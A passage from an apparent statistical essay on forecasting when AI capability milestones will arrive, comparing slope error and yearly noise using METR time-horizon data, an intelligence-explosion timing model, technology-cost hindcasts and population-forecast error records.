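With the cut-off normal distribution, the average crossing date is still infinite. Slopes just above zero are unlikely, but they produce waits of centuries or more. Aalen and Gjessing show that the density in the combined model falls only as 1/t² at late dates, which is too slow for the average to be finite. The median and the 80% range are unaffected, but the average date in a simulation can jump whenever a sampled slope is close to zero. A gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as in the running example avoids this and, for slope error alone, gives an average wait of about 5.5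 years for 15 doublings. The median wait is still close to five years, so even a finite average is later than the date by which half the histories have crossed.

### Milestones that move together

Forecasters often give dates for several milestones on one trend. The errors in those dates are related, but in different ways for slope error and yearly noise.

A forecaster who expects three doublings a year will expect a milestone 3 doublings away to arrive after one year and another 15 doublings away to arrive after five. If the nearer one takes 18 months and slope error is the only error, growth is a third slower than expected. The farther milestone will then arrive after 7.5 years, because the two times always keep a ratio of five to one. If yearly noise is the only error, the remaining 12 doublings still take an average of four years, so the farther milestone is expected after 5.5 years.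 For κ = 0.5, the central estimate is about 6.5 years, since the delay is partly evidence of a lower slope.

Even with noise alone, the two dates have a correlation of √(3/15), or about 0.45, because both histories share the first 3 doublings. The correlation rises to about 0.77 for κ = 0.5, using the approximation that divides level errors by the slope. With slope error alone, either date can be calculated from the other.

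A forecaster can accidentally lose this connection when splitting a forecast into stages. Suppose they divide the 15 doublings into five stages of 3, give each stage the date range for slope error alone, and sample the stages independently. Each stage has a reasonable range, but slow stages tend to cancel fast ones, which a shared slope would not allow. By the same approximation, the standard deviation of the total is 0.67 years instead of 1.5, the value for κ = 0. The forecaster has treated slope error as yearly noise. To avoid this, a simulation should draw the slope once for each history and use it for all the stages.

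The shared slope also affects any plan that depends on the time between two milestones, such as a warning sign and the capability it warns of. If the slope is higher than expected, the warning comes earlier and there is less time between it and the capability. In the example, the central forecast puts the two milestones four years apart. With a slope of 4.15 doublings a year, the first arrives after about nine months and the second less than three years later.

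### When the measure is the best model so far

The Wiener process can fall as well as rise, but forecasters usually follow the best model so far, whose true ability cannot fall below an earlier record. This difference does not affect the crossing date if the best level so far is the highest point the underlying process has reached, because that highest point reaches the milestone at the same moment the process first does. *On competing risk and degradation processes* uses this fact to model the failure of components.

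Gaps between releases add a delay, because the best available model stays at one level until a better one comes out. People see the crossing only at the first release after the underlying trend has passed the milestone. If releases come exactly every three months, the average delay is a month and a half. If they come completely at random with the same average gap, the average delay is three months, because the trend is more likely to cross during a long gap than a short one.

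The delay does not grow with the distance to the milestone. It matters for a milestone 3 doublings away, where the whole 80% range for κ = 0 is about nine months wide, but adds little to a range of several years. It also depends on how the milestone is defined. A developer can have a sufficiently capable model for months before releasing it, so a forecast should specify whether it is about the date the developer has the model or the date of public release.

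Measurement error acts in the opposite direction. An overrated model's score can remain the record until another model beats it. When several models are about equally good, the highest score also tends to come from one that was overrated. With three models of equal true ability and a measurement error of half a doubling, the highest score overstates their ability by an average of 0.42 doublings. At 3 doublings a year, that makes the milestone appear about seven weeks early. If the forecast also started from a record score with a similar bias, most of this error cancels.

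### Progress that arrives in random steps

Releases make the record advance in steps even if research advances smoothly. Research itself might also advance in steps, with important ideas arriving at random times. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) work out how this would affect the timing of an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen within months. In their model, the timing is random even though the parameters are fixed and known.

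In the model, capability A stays constant until the next idea arrives, then jumps by a fixed percentage. The waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, so a long wait does not make the next idea more likely to come soon. Ideas arrive at a rate proportional to A raised to the power 0.39, so more capable AI finds them faster. The exponent is 1.40, for the returns to research effort, minus 1.01, for how fast new ideas get harder to find. Both are central estimates from a 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues.

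Li and colleagues start the model at a growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. If each idea doubles capability, each takes on average 0.76 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many of these shrinking waits add up to a finite time, so capability in the model becomes infinite at a finite time, called the explosion time. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where their equations break down and do not predict infinite capability.

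Without randomness, the explosion comes after 16.65 months. With randomness, the spread depends on the size of the steps:

| Gain from each idea | 5% quantile (months) | Mean (months) | 95% quantile (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 | 16.7 | 17.9 |
| 10% | 13.4 | 17.0 | 21.0 |
| Doubling | 9.7 | 19.0 | 31.9 |
| Tenfold | 6.9 | 25.2 | 57.0 |

All four cases start at the same growth rate on a logarithmic scale. When ideas are small, the total depends on many random waits, whose variations mostly cancel. The first few waits matter much more when ideas are large, and one slow start can delay everything that follows.

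By contrast, a longer climb reduces the relative uncertainty in the random walk. If doublings arrived at random but at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the wait would be 33% of its average for nine doublings and 18% for thirty. In the accelerating model with ideas that each produce one doubling, it is about 40% for nine doublings and never falls below 37%, because the later doublings happen too quickly to average out the randomness in the early ones.

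The relative uncertainty about the remaining time does not shrink as the explosion approaches. If each idea produces one doubling, the remaining time always averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5% quantile of 2.1 times and a 95% quantile of 7.1 times. The range narrows in months only because the doubling time gets shorter. This uncertainty comes from ideas that have not arrived yet, so more data can't reduce it.

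Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Changing the assumed size of an idea changes the 90% range from less than three months to more than four years, yet that size doesn't correspond directly to anything measurable. The model also leaves out limits on computing power and data. Its assumption about how soon an improvement can help with research matters even more. In a related model where this takes a fixed time, however short, capability never becomes infinite.

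When Li and colleagues make the growth exponent uncertain as well, very late dates become much more likely. They use an illustrative distribution, based on one published estimate, that gives an explosion a 74% chance of happening. If it does happen, the median wait in the version without random arrivals is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. With a known exponent and doubling-sized ideas, the chance of waiting more than five years is well below one in a thousand. Exponents just above zero produce the very long waits and make the average wait infinite, as slopes just above zero do in the simpler model.

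## Estimating both errors from the trend data

The date ranges so far used invented values for slope error and yearly noise. A forecaster has to estimate both from data, usually a single series of AI models covering a few years. Such a series contains less information about either error than you might expect from the number of models in it.

### What another model adds

Suppose a series covers m years and contains N models, released at even intervals. If the truth is a straight line with independent scatter of variance s², the variance of the fitted slope is roughly

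12s²/(Nm²).

Each model is a separate measurement of the same trend line, so quadrupling the number of models halves the standard error of the slope.

If the true trend is a random walk with yearly noise of variance K², the estimated slope has variance K²/m, where m is the number of years the data span, regardless of the number of models N. Sixty models released over six years give the same slope estimate as the first and last alone. The other 58 still help to estimate K, because we can measure how far growth between consecutive releases strayed from its average.

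METR had this problem when preparing its first trend. Kwa and colleagues started with nine models from 2023 and 2024 and tasks that take people at least a minute. Horizons doubled about every six months in those data, but about every three months for the 2024 models alone. More models from the same two years would have done little to settle which slope to extend, so they wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and thirty seconds. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could do some of these tasks, which extended the record back to 2019. In a random walk, going from two years of data to six cuts the variance of the estimated slope to a third.

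The longer record starts with a weak measurement. GPT-2 could not run in METR's agent software, so the researchers measured its horizon on the few-second tasks and scored it zero on everything else. Removing the zeros made almost no difference. If GPT-2's horizon is wrong by one doubling, the random-walk slope over six years is wrong by a sixth of a doubling a year, or about a tenth of its value.

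### Separating measurement error from yearly noise

AI ability accumulates and is also hard to measure, so neither the line nor the plain random walk fits it well. A state-space model combines them. The true level follows a random walk with drift, but the forecaster sees only a measured level, which is the true level plus a new error each time. With e(t) for the measurement error in year t, measured growth is

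g(t) = μ + n(t) + e(t) − e(t−1).

An overrated model makes growth look fast in the year before it and slow in the year after. Yearly noise has no such effect, because the shocks are independent. Measured growth in any year therefore has variance K² + 2s², while growth in two neighbouring years has covariance −s². (Covariance is the average product of two deviations, and it is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.)

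The variance of measured growth and the covariance between neighbouring years are enough to find both K and s. Suppose the variance is 0.9 and the covariance is −0.25. Then s² is 0.25, so the measurement error s is half a doubling. K² is 0.9 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the yearly noise K is about 0.63 doublings.

The variance of a slope estimated from the two ends of the record is K²/m + 2s²/m². With six years of data and the same numbers, yearly noise contributes 0.067 and measurement error contributes 0.014. Perfect measurements would therefore remove only about a sixth of the variance, and reducing the rest would require a longer record.

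Ecologists have the same difficulty estimating wildlife trends, because animals have good and bad years and people make mistakes when counting them. In 2009, Humbert, Mills and colleagues tested the line, the random walk and the state-space model on simulated populations in *A better way to estimate population trends*. For each set of conditions, they generated 5,000 histories lasting between 5 and 50 years. They calculated a 50% interval for each slope estimate, which should contain the true slope half the time.

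All three methods got the slope about right on average, but their intervals differed a lot. The regression's intervals were too narrow once the variance of real fluctuations reached a tenth of the variance of counting error, and longer or more complete records made them worse. The random walk's intervals were good when real fluctuations had more than five times the variance of counting error, but too wide when counting error had the larger variance. The share of the state-space model's intervals that contained the true slope was rarely more than ten percentage points from 50%, and it got closer as the record grew.

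Humbert and colleagues advised wildlife managers to skip some yearly counts and spend the money on better counts or a longer series. They suggested using the state-space model with at least ten years of data and at least five counts. METR's series covers a little over seven years, and its published doubling times come from regressions, which do not separate the two errors.

Slope error and yearly noise would be hard to separate in METR's data. On METR's original tasks, the best horizon was 8.5 minutes at the end of 2023, 39 minutes at the end of 2024 and 289 minutes at the end of 2025, so it doubled 2.2 times in 2024 and 2.9 times in 2025. One way to judge this difference is to compare it with a measurement error estimated from outside the series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, lists horizons for five models that attempted the same tasks under two sets of testing software.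 Each model's two horizons differed by up to a factor of 1.5, which implies a measurement error of about a quarter of a doubling per model.

With a measurement error of that size and no yearly noise, growth in two neighbouring years would typically differ by about 0.6 doublings. The actual difference is 0.7, which suggests that measurement error alone could explain why growth looks faster in 2025 than in 2024. These calculations are not METR's.

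That doesn't mean yearly noise is zero. From the two growth rates alone, Student's t distribution gives a 95% range for average growth of −1.9 to 6.9 doublings a year. METR's regression on models since 2023 gives a much narrower range, 1.7 to 2.8, because its interval leaves out yearly noise.

### What METR's intervals cover

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and redoing the analysis on each. For each of 10,000 samples, they drew task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks within each family, then runs of each task.

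Every sample used the same models and release dates, so the interval reflects how the slope might have differed if METR had tested those models on other tasks, but not if a few discoveries had come earlier or later. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 doublings a year for the slope. Yearly noise of 0.42 doublings would add about as much variance again to a slope estimated from a six-year record.

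More runs of the same tasks would help little, because an AI's attempts at a task tend to end the same way. In a 2026 study of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's runs at a task had the same result 83% of the time, whereas a variant of METR's model that treats the runs as independent would predict about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

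In 2025, Kwa and colleagues also tested how sensitive their forecast for the one-month milestone was to different sources of error. For each source, they made 10,000 random changes to the data, redrawing the tasks, the runs or the set of models, or multiplying the human times by random factors. They also varied how they weighted tasks and fitted the success curves. Combining these errors gave an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. Most of the width came from the choice of tasks and the variation between runs.

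METR warned that most of its uncertainty came from possible future changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the results apply to real work, neither of which the analysis included. The two-year range therefore mainly reflects how well METR had measured the past trend.

Yearly noise would widen the range even if the true slope never changes. If that noise is half a doubling, an illustrative value, a rough calculation that includes it in both the six past years and the years still to come widens the 80% range from two years to nearly three.

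The starting year had a larger effect than any of this. When Kwa and colleagues extended the 2024–2025 trend instead, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, roughly two years before their main estimate. They had much less confidence in this version, which used only six models.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, resamples models instead of tasks. It extends METR's trend to a workday, workweek, workmonth and workyear, using one line fitted to data from 2019 onward and another fitted to data from 2023 onward. It repeats this 10,000 times with different selections of models. It notes that its ranges reflect variation between the selected models, not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

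Resampling individual models captures some yearly noise, but probably too little. If one year brings an important advance, several later models will lie above the line because of it. Resampling treats these models as separate evidence, even though they all reflect the same advance. Resampling whole years would keep them together, but there are too few years for that to work well.

### When new tasks change the slope

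METR's January 2026 update also added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new doubling times show how much the slope depends on the tasks and the starting year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One-month milestone, new tasks |
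|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. The dates extend each new slope from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks. These dates are not METR's.

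The new interval for models since 2023 excludes both the 196 days and the 89 days, and puts the milestone between May 2027 and February 2028. The other two starting years give dates outside that range. A forecaster who picks one starting year and reports only its interval leaves out the uncertainty about which years to use. Determining whether growth really sped up in 2024 requires other evidence.

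The slope since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three models released before 2023. The slope since 2023 became steeper because the horizon estimates for the earlier models, two versions of GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the later models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, rose by 55% and 11%.

After 2023, horizons grew by 2.2 doublings a year on the old tasks and 2.8 on the new ones. Over a five-year forecast, that gap adds up to almost three doublings, or a factor of about 7.5. An error that tilts the whole series repeats in every year of the forecast, as slope error does.

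The new estimate of 131 days is only just inside the old bootstrap interval, which starts at 129. METR points out that the interval shows what an entirely new set of tasks might give, whereas 155 of the old tasks are still in use. Some of the change may also come from the update covering fewer models. But resampling old tasks can't show the effect of a kind of task that the old suite lacked, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It describes this as a slight change in the quantity it is estimating. If so, the two suites have different true slopes, and a forecast should specify which suite defines the milestone.

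The random-walk estimate, which uses only the first GPT-4 model and Opus 4.5, changes less than the regression. Its doubling time falls 12%, from 172 days on the old tasks to 151 on the new ones, while the regression's falls 21%. Two of the largest revisions were to models in between, which the random-walk estimate ignores. It would have changed more than the regression if the largest revision had been to Opus 4.5.

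Horizons calculated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public projects, provide a second series with its own slope error. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days in 2024 on this series, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks for models from the same year. They traced the gap to the task times, which were people's estimates. The estimates were too short for the easiest problems, which made the weaker, older models look worse than they were and the trend look steeper.

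METR's 80% horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In the 2025 paper, its doubling time was 213 days, almost the same as for the 50% horizon. This agreement is weak evidence that the slope is right, because both horizons come from the same runs of the same tasks, and a bias in the tasks would affect both.

### Errors at the frontier

A large error in one model's horizon matters most when that model is the newest, because the newest model sets the forecast's starting level and strongly influences the slope. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how large such errors could be. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, because few of METR's tasks were hard enough to test its limits.

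In one test he gave Opus 4.6 a perfect record on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. The fitted curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%.

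Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, also lowered Opus 4.6's horizon. The drop was 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

He was least sure about the human times. He estimated that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have human timings. With errors this large, the longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, which makes the best models' horizons too long.

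To estimate how much errors in the times affect the horizons, Barry added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that the best models' horizons should be about 30% lower, though he couldn't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed.

These corrections lower the end of the trend much more than its start, so they would flatten the slope. A 30% cut is about half a doubling. If it applied only to the last model in a three-year record, it would lengthen a random-walk doubling time from 131 days to 139, and a 60% cut would lengthen it to 155. The milestone would come later both because growth is slower and because the starting point is lower.

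Barry's alternatives mostly stayed within METR's wide intervals for single models, and he still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Corrections can also raise the horizons. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

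The nearly flat stretch of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes might also have distorted the slope, because the best models crossed most of it between early 2023 and the end of 2024. METR's published trend seems to avoid most of this distortion. The ability scores from Nguyen and Fithian's models, once put on METR's scale, almost exactly matched METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's model assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. This smooths over the flat stretch, so METR's plot records growth in ability on these tasks well, even where the horizon in minutes is wrong. The flat stretch therefore gives little reason to change the past slope.

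There is a reason to be less sure of the future slope: METR's older tasks stop at about 30 hours, and the milestone is 167 hours. If difficulty rises slowly with task length in that range, AI will reach a one-month horizon sooner than the line predicts, and if it rises steeply, later. The original suite has no tasks in that range, so neither the bootstrap nor a state-space model fitted to its results can estimate this error. Before extending the older line with results from the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, forecasters will have to check whether another doubling of task length still represents the same gain in ability.

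## Estimating both errors from past forecasts in other fields

AI's trend data cover too few years to show how often a trend that has held for six years keeps its slope for the next ten. Researchers who study technology costs and populations have longer records and can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened later. Statistical agencies published some of these forecasts at the time. The others are hindcasts, which researchers make afterward using only the data up to a chosen past date.

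### Separating the two errors

The usual procedure sorts the errors by lead time, squares them and averages the squares at each lead time. If Alho's model is right and S is constant, the averages should follow

K²h + Vh²,

where K² is the variance of the yearly noise and V is the variance of the slope error. The forecaster finds the values of K² and V that fit best, and κ is then V/(K² + V), as Keilman explains in the 2009 lecture notes on Alho's model.

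Dividing each average by its lead time leaves K² + Vh, a straight line that is flat if there is only yearly noise and rises if there is slope error. In the running example with κ = 0.5, the mean squared errors at one, two and three years are 0.81, 2.43 and 4.86. Dividing by the lead time gives 0.81, 1.22 and 1.62. These rise by about 0.4 a year, so V is about 0.4, and subtracting that from the one-year value of 0.81 leaves about 0.4 for K².

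The errors have to be measured from zero before they are squared. If every forecast in the record was too high, subtracting the average error first would remove the error they all shared. *Empirical errors and predicted errors in fertility, mortality and migration forecasts* (Keilman and Pham, 2004) distinguishes the standard deviation, which leaves out shared bias, from the root mean squared error, which includes it. Keilman's procedure keeps the bias because there is no reason to expect future forecasts to avoid it.

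Keilman also describes a version that uses the median absolute error at each lead time, so that a war or an epidemic has little influence on the result. This usually gives a smaller estimate of uncertainty, which suits a forecast of normal times. Mean squared errors are better for a date range that should allow for a comparable shock to AI development.

The second method is to check whether the yearly errors within each forecast resemble one another. Suppose a researcher has tracked many forecasts for five years each. Yearly noise scatters each forecast's errors around their own average, with a variance of, say, 0.40. Both slope error and leftover noise move the five-year averages away from zero, and the noise contributes 0.40/5 = 0.08 to their mean square. If that mean square is 0.48, slope error accounts for the other 0.40, and κ is again 0.5.

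Both methods need more than one forecast, each tracked for at least two years. κ can't be estimated from one-year errors alone, however many there are, and a single forecast contains only one slope error, even if it is tracked for twenty years.

### How overlap reduces the evidence

A ten-year forecast from 1990 and another from 1991 share nine of their ten years. If progress was unusually fast in those years, both forecasts will be too low. A 34-year price series allows 406 hindcasts that each estimate the slope from five yearly changes, but it contains only two non-overlapping stretches of five years of data followed by ten years of forecast.

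The number of independent forecasts needed is large when κ is small. At ten years, raising κ from 0 to 0.05 increases the error variance by 45%. Even if the size of a one-year error is known exactly, detecting that increase with reasonable confidence takes about 40 independent ten-year forecasts, or four centuries of a single series. Using only the correlation between first-year and second-year errors would take about 1,600 forecasts. (Both numbers are rough calculations from the formula, not published results.)

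Researchers therefore pool many series, such as the costs of different technologies or the populations of different countries. Pooling helps only to the extent that the series are independent. For example, the fall in Western birth rates in the 1970s surprised forecasters in many countries at once, and Keilman and Pham report that some forecasts from those years put birth rates up to 80% too high.

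### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond ran the largest test of the random walk with drift. For each of 53 technologies, they took five yearly changes in cost, estimated the slope and the yearly noise, and forecast the cost in every later year of the series. Then they moved forward one year and repeated the process. This produced 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 had lead times of up to 20 years. To pool errors across technologies with different amounts of noise, they divided each error by the yearly noise estimated from the same five changes.

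The squared errors grew roughly in proportion to h + h²/m, as the model predicts, where m = 5 is the number of yearly changes in each window.

Farmer and Lafond couldn't use a standard significance test because the forecast errors overlapped. Instead, they simulated the whole dataset many times, with the same number of technologies and the same lengths of series, and made the same hindcasts on each copy, so that the simulated errors overlapped as the real ones did. The simulations with independent yearly shocks predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones, a gap far too large to be explained by chance. A date range based on independent shocks would therefore have needed to be about 40% wider.

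The spillover parameter of 0.63 fitted well at all lead times from 1 to 20 years, although the errors at one year were near the edge of the simulated range. This parameter is separate from κ. At long lead times it enlarges the h and h² terms by about the same factor, so it barely changes their relative sizes.

Farmer and Lafond considered two other explanations for the large errors. Occasional extreme years would mainly have raised the errors at short lead times. Correlations lasting many years would have made the errors grow faster with lead time than they did.

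Some of the spillover may come from how people recorded the costs. Many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes growth in neighbouring years look correlated even when the underlying shocks are independent. In theory, yearly averaging alone would produce a spillover parameter of about 0.27, close to 0.25, the mean of Farmer and Lafond's estimates for individual technologies. Yearly averaging can't explain the rest of the 0.63. METR dates each horizon by a model's release, so its series shouldn't have this artificial correlation.

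Allowing for the spillover in the central forecast reduced the errors by only a few percent, but the spillover matters much more for the width of the range.

### Longer windows forecast better

Farmer and Lafond used such short windows to get as many hindcasts as possible. When they tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, the errors fell with each increase, by roughly the amount the model predicts if the slope stays constant. For a ten-year forecast, the sum h + h²/m falls from 35 with four changes to about 16 with sixteen.

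This is the study's best evidence on whether the slopes changed. If they had changed often, data from 16 years earlier would have reflected an outdated trend, and the longer windows should have done worse. Results looked similar for windows of up to 35 changes, but only five technologies had records that long.

For the average technology in this sample, discarding old data made forecasts worse. This counts against the common habit in AI forecasting of extending the most recent and fastest part of the trend. A forecaster who extends METR's trend from 2024 instead of 2019 needs a specific reason to think the slope changed, such as a new training method.

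### Which technologies were in the sample

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They excluded the other 13, including crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

They made this selection using each technology's full record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power in its early years could not have known that it would be excluded. The sample therefore has too few trends that began well and then failed, which are the cases with the largest slope errors. Farmer and Lafond showed that removing a random half of the technologies barely changed how the errors grew, but they drew that half from technologies that had already passed the selection, so the test could not show the effect of the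 exclusions.

A few long series also supply much of the sample, because the number of possible hindcasts grows with the square of a series' length. We calculate from the series lengths in the paper that US milk prices, with 79 years of data, supplied 2,701 of the 8,212 hindcasts. They supplied a fifth of the hindcasts at lead times up to 20 years and almost half of those at exactly 20 years, for which only nine technologies had enough data. Milk got cheaper by about 2% a year, so it isn't an obvious guide to AI. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not change the main results, but reweighting can't add more long series.

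At long lead times, progress tended to be slightly slower than the hindcasts predicted. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could be due to chance. Beyond that, there is some evidence of a real bias, but it comes from few technologies.

### Faster technologies were more volatile

Technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly noise. The table shows Farmer and Lafond's estimates for the five fastest, converted to halvings of cost per year, which are comparable to doublings of capability.

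| Technology | Average speed (halvings a year) | Yearly noise (halvings) | Noise as a share of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 99% |
| Hard disks | 0.84 | 0.46 | 55% |
| Transistors | 0.72 | 0.35 | 48% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Laser diodes | 0.52 | 0.42 | 81% |

Across all 53 technologies, a straight line in which noise rises by 0.76 for each unit of speed accounted for 87% of the variation in noise, but a few fast technologies strongly influence that line. A fit on logarithmic scales, which reduces their influence, accounted for 73% of the variation. In that fit, noise rose with speed to the power 0.72, which is somewhat less than proportionally.

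Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that whatever speeds up progress also magnifies its fluctuations.

The relationship removes most of the advantage that a fast trend seems to offer for dating a milestone. If noise is a fixed share c of speed, the earlier formula for the standard deviation of a crossing date, √(DK²/μ³), becomes

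c × √(D/μ),

which is c times the square root of the expected wait in years. Speed no longer matters except through the wait. For a milestone five years away, noise alone then gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 years if c is 0.5 and 2.2 years if c is 1. The running example, with 0.9 doublings of noise on a speed of 3, has a c of only 0.3 and gives 0.67 years. Its noise is low compared with any of the five technologies in the table.

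### What old population forecasts showed

Population forecasters have a record of published forecasts, which the technology hindcasts lack. Published forecasts include errors of judgment as well as errors of extrapolation.

The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) fitted a model to the errors in United Nations population forecasts made between 1970 and 1990. The model had the h term for unpredictable years, the h² term for a wrong initial growth rate, and a term in h³ for growth rates that gradually drift away from the forecast. Fitting only the h and h² terms to errors that include such drift would put some of the drift into the h² term and make the estimate of κ too high.

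The panel treated countries as partial repetitions of the same experiment, but the errors were highly correlated over time and the estimates for individual countries were unstable. Some of the estimated variances were negative, which a true variance can't be, so the panel set them to zero. It then averaged the estimates within ten regions and kept a separate volatility for each country.

Not knowing the split was a large source of uncertainty. When the panel allowed for errors in the estimated shares of the three terms, the top of Mexico's 95% range at 50 years rose from 1.7 to 2.3 times the central forecast, while the range at ten years narrowed slightly. Different splits can fit the short-term errors about equally well and still imply very different errors decades ahead.

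The width of the range also depended on the period the data covered. For the United States, the top of the panel's 95% range at 50 years was 15% above the central forecast. In an earlier forecast based on data from the whole twentieth century, it was 37% above. The panel concluded that the three decades after 1970 had been unusually calm in the United States. Pooling countries did not fully correct for this, and a forecaster with data from only those decades would have had little reason to suspect they were unusual.

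### Too few long forecasts

Keilman and Pham had a similar problem when they studied fertility forecasts in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland for the collection *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (Lutz and Goldstein, 2004). They assembled 139 series of predicted birth rates from official forecasts published since about 1970. Many of the series were high, middle and low versions of the same forecast, so there were far fewer separate forecasts.

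The standard deviation of the errors rose from less than 0.1 children per woman in the first year to between 0.2 and 0.3 after five years, then levelled off. Between five and ten years, it grew by a factor of 1.35 in Norway and only 1.08 in Sweden. Yearly noise alone would have produced a factor of 1.41, and slope error alone a factor of 2, so fitting κ to these numbers would give zero or a negative value.

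Keilman and Pham warned against concluding from the flat part that long forecasts are no harder than short ones. Their data ended in 2000, so they had few errors at long lead times, and all of those came from the 1990s, when birth rates were fairly stable. AI forecasts will have the same problem for years. The only ten-year errors available in 2030 will come from forecasts made by 2020, and those forecasts will all cover much the same years of AI progress.

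Researchers can get around the shortage by using naive forecasts, which apply a simple rule to any past date. For fertility, the rule is that birth rates stay the same, which is close to what official forecasters often assumed. For mortality, the rule is that death rates keep falling at a constant pace. Keilman notes that official American mortality forecasts since the Second World War had been no better than naive ones.

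This gave Keilman and Pham up to 101 errors for each lead time from 0 to 50 years. At 50 years, their standard deviation was around 0.4 children per woman in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and the resulting ranges agreed well with those from a statistical model of twentieth-century birth rates. But those 101 errors cover only about 150 years, or three separate 50-year periods per country.

Old errors are a useful guide only if forecasters haven't since become much better. Keilman (2008), in *European Demographic Forecasts Have Not Become More Accurate*, found no improvement over 25 years in the official demographic forecasts of 14 European countries, despite richer data and more sophisticated methods.

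### Published values of κ

The joint forecast for 18 European countries is the main source of published values. Graziani and Keilman describe where these values came from, as do Keilman's lecture notes. The last column, calculated as (1 − κ)/κ, shows when slope error becomes as large as yearly noise.

| Forecast | κ | Basis | Lead time at which the two errors are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility, 18 countries | 0 | Long series from six countries | Never |
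| Mortality, 18 countries | 0.05 | Judgment | 19 years |
| Mortality, Finland | 0.15 | Finnish data | About 6 years |
| Net migration, seven countries including France and the UK | Below 0.2 | Each country's data | More than 4 years |
| Net migration, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland | Above 0.4 | Each country's data | Less than 1.5 years |

These values differ so much that there is no typical κ to apply to AI forecasts. They also depend on the forecasting method. A κ of zero for fertility means that changes in birth rates were close to independent from year to year, so a forecast of no change had no persistent slope error. If a forecaster had instead extended the last five years' trend, the error in the estimated slope would have repeated every year, and κ would have been above zero for the same countries and years.

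In Graziani and Keilman's simulation for Italy, raising κ for fertility from 0 to 0.02 widened the 80% range by 7% in 2015 and by 31% in 2050. Raising it to 0.05 widened the range by 14% in 2015 and by 75% in 2050. A record of a few decades would hardly be enough to distinguish these three values of κ.

Researchers have only recently had enough data to check how such probability ranges perform. Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, checked a forecast for Norway covering 2003 to 2023. At the 20-year horizon, the predicted distributions were most accurate for deaths below age 75, less accurate for births, and less accurate still for deaths above age 80. The distributions for migration were less accurate than those for births or deaths throughout. A range that suits one quantity may therefore be wrong for another, even within one country.

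### Whether these records apply to AI

The technology hindcasts closely resemble AI forecasts in how little data they used. Most used only six years of data, about as much as METR had when it first published its trend, and they forecast up to 20 years ahead. They show that a forecaster can get a useful range from a record that short if the range is wide enough.

AI's own series is too short to provide this evidence. With one observation a year from 2019 to 2026, Farmer and Lafond's procedure would produce only three hindcasts, two for one year ahead and one for two years ahead. An AI forecaster therefore has to use evidence from other technologies or rely on judgment.

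Borrowing these estimates requires assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of random process with different speeds and volatilities, which Farmer and Lafond call a bold assumption. It is more doubtful for AI than for most technologies. METR's horizon has grown by about 1.7 doublings a year since 2019, faster than the cost of any of the 53 technologies fell. The horizon also measures what AI can do, while the 53 series measure what something costs. Changes in quality make even costs hard to compare over time (a television today is a different product from one in 1960), and METR's changes of tasks make its horizons hard to compare for the same reason.

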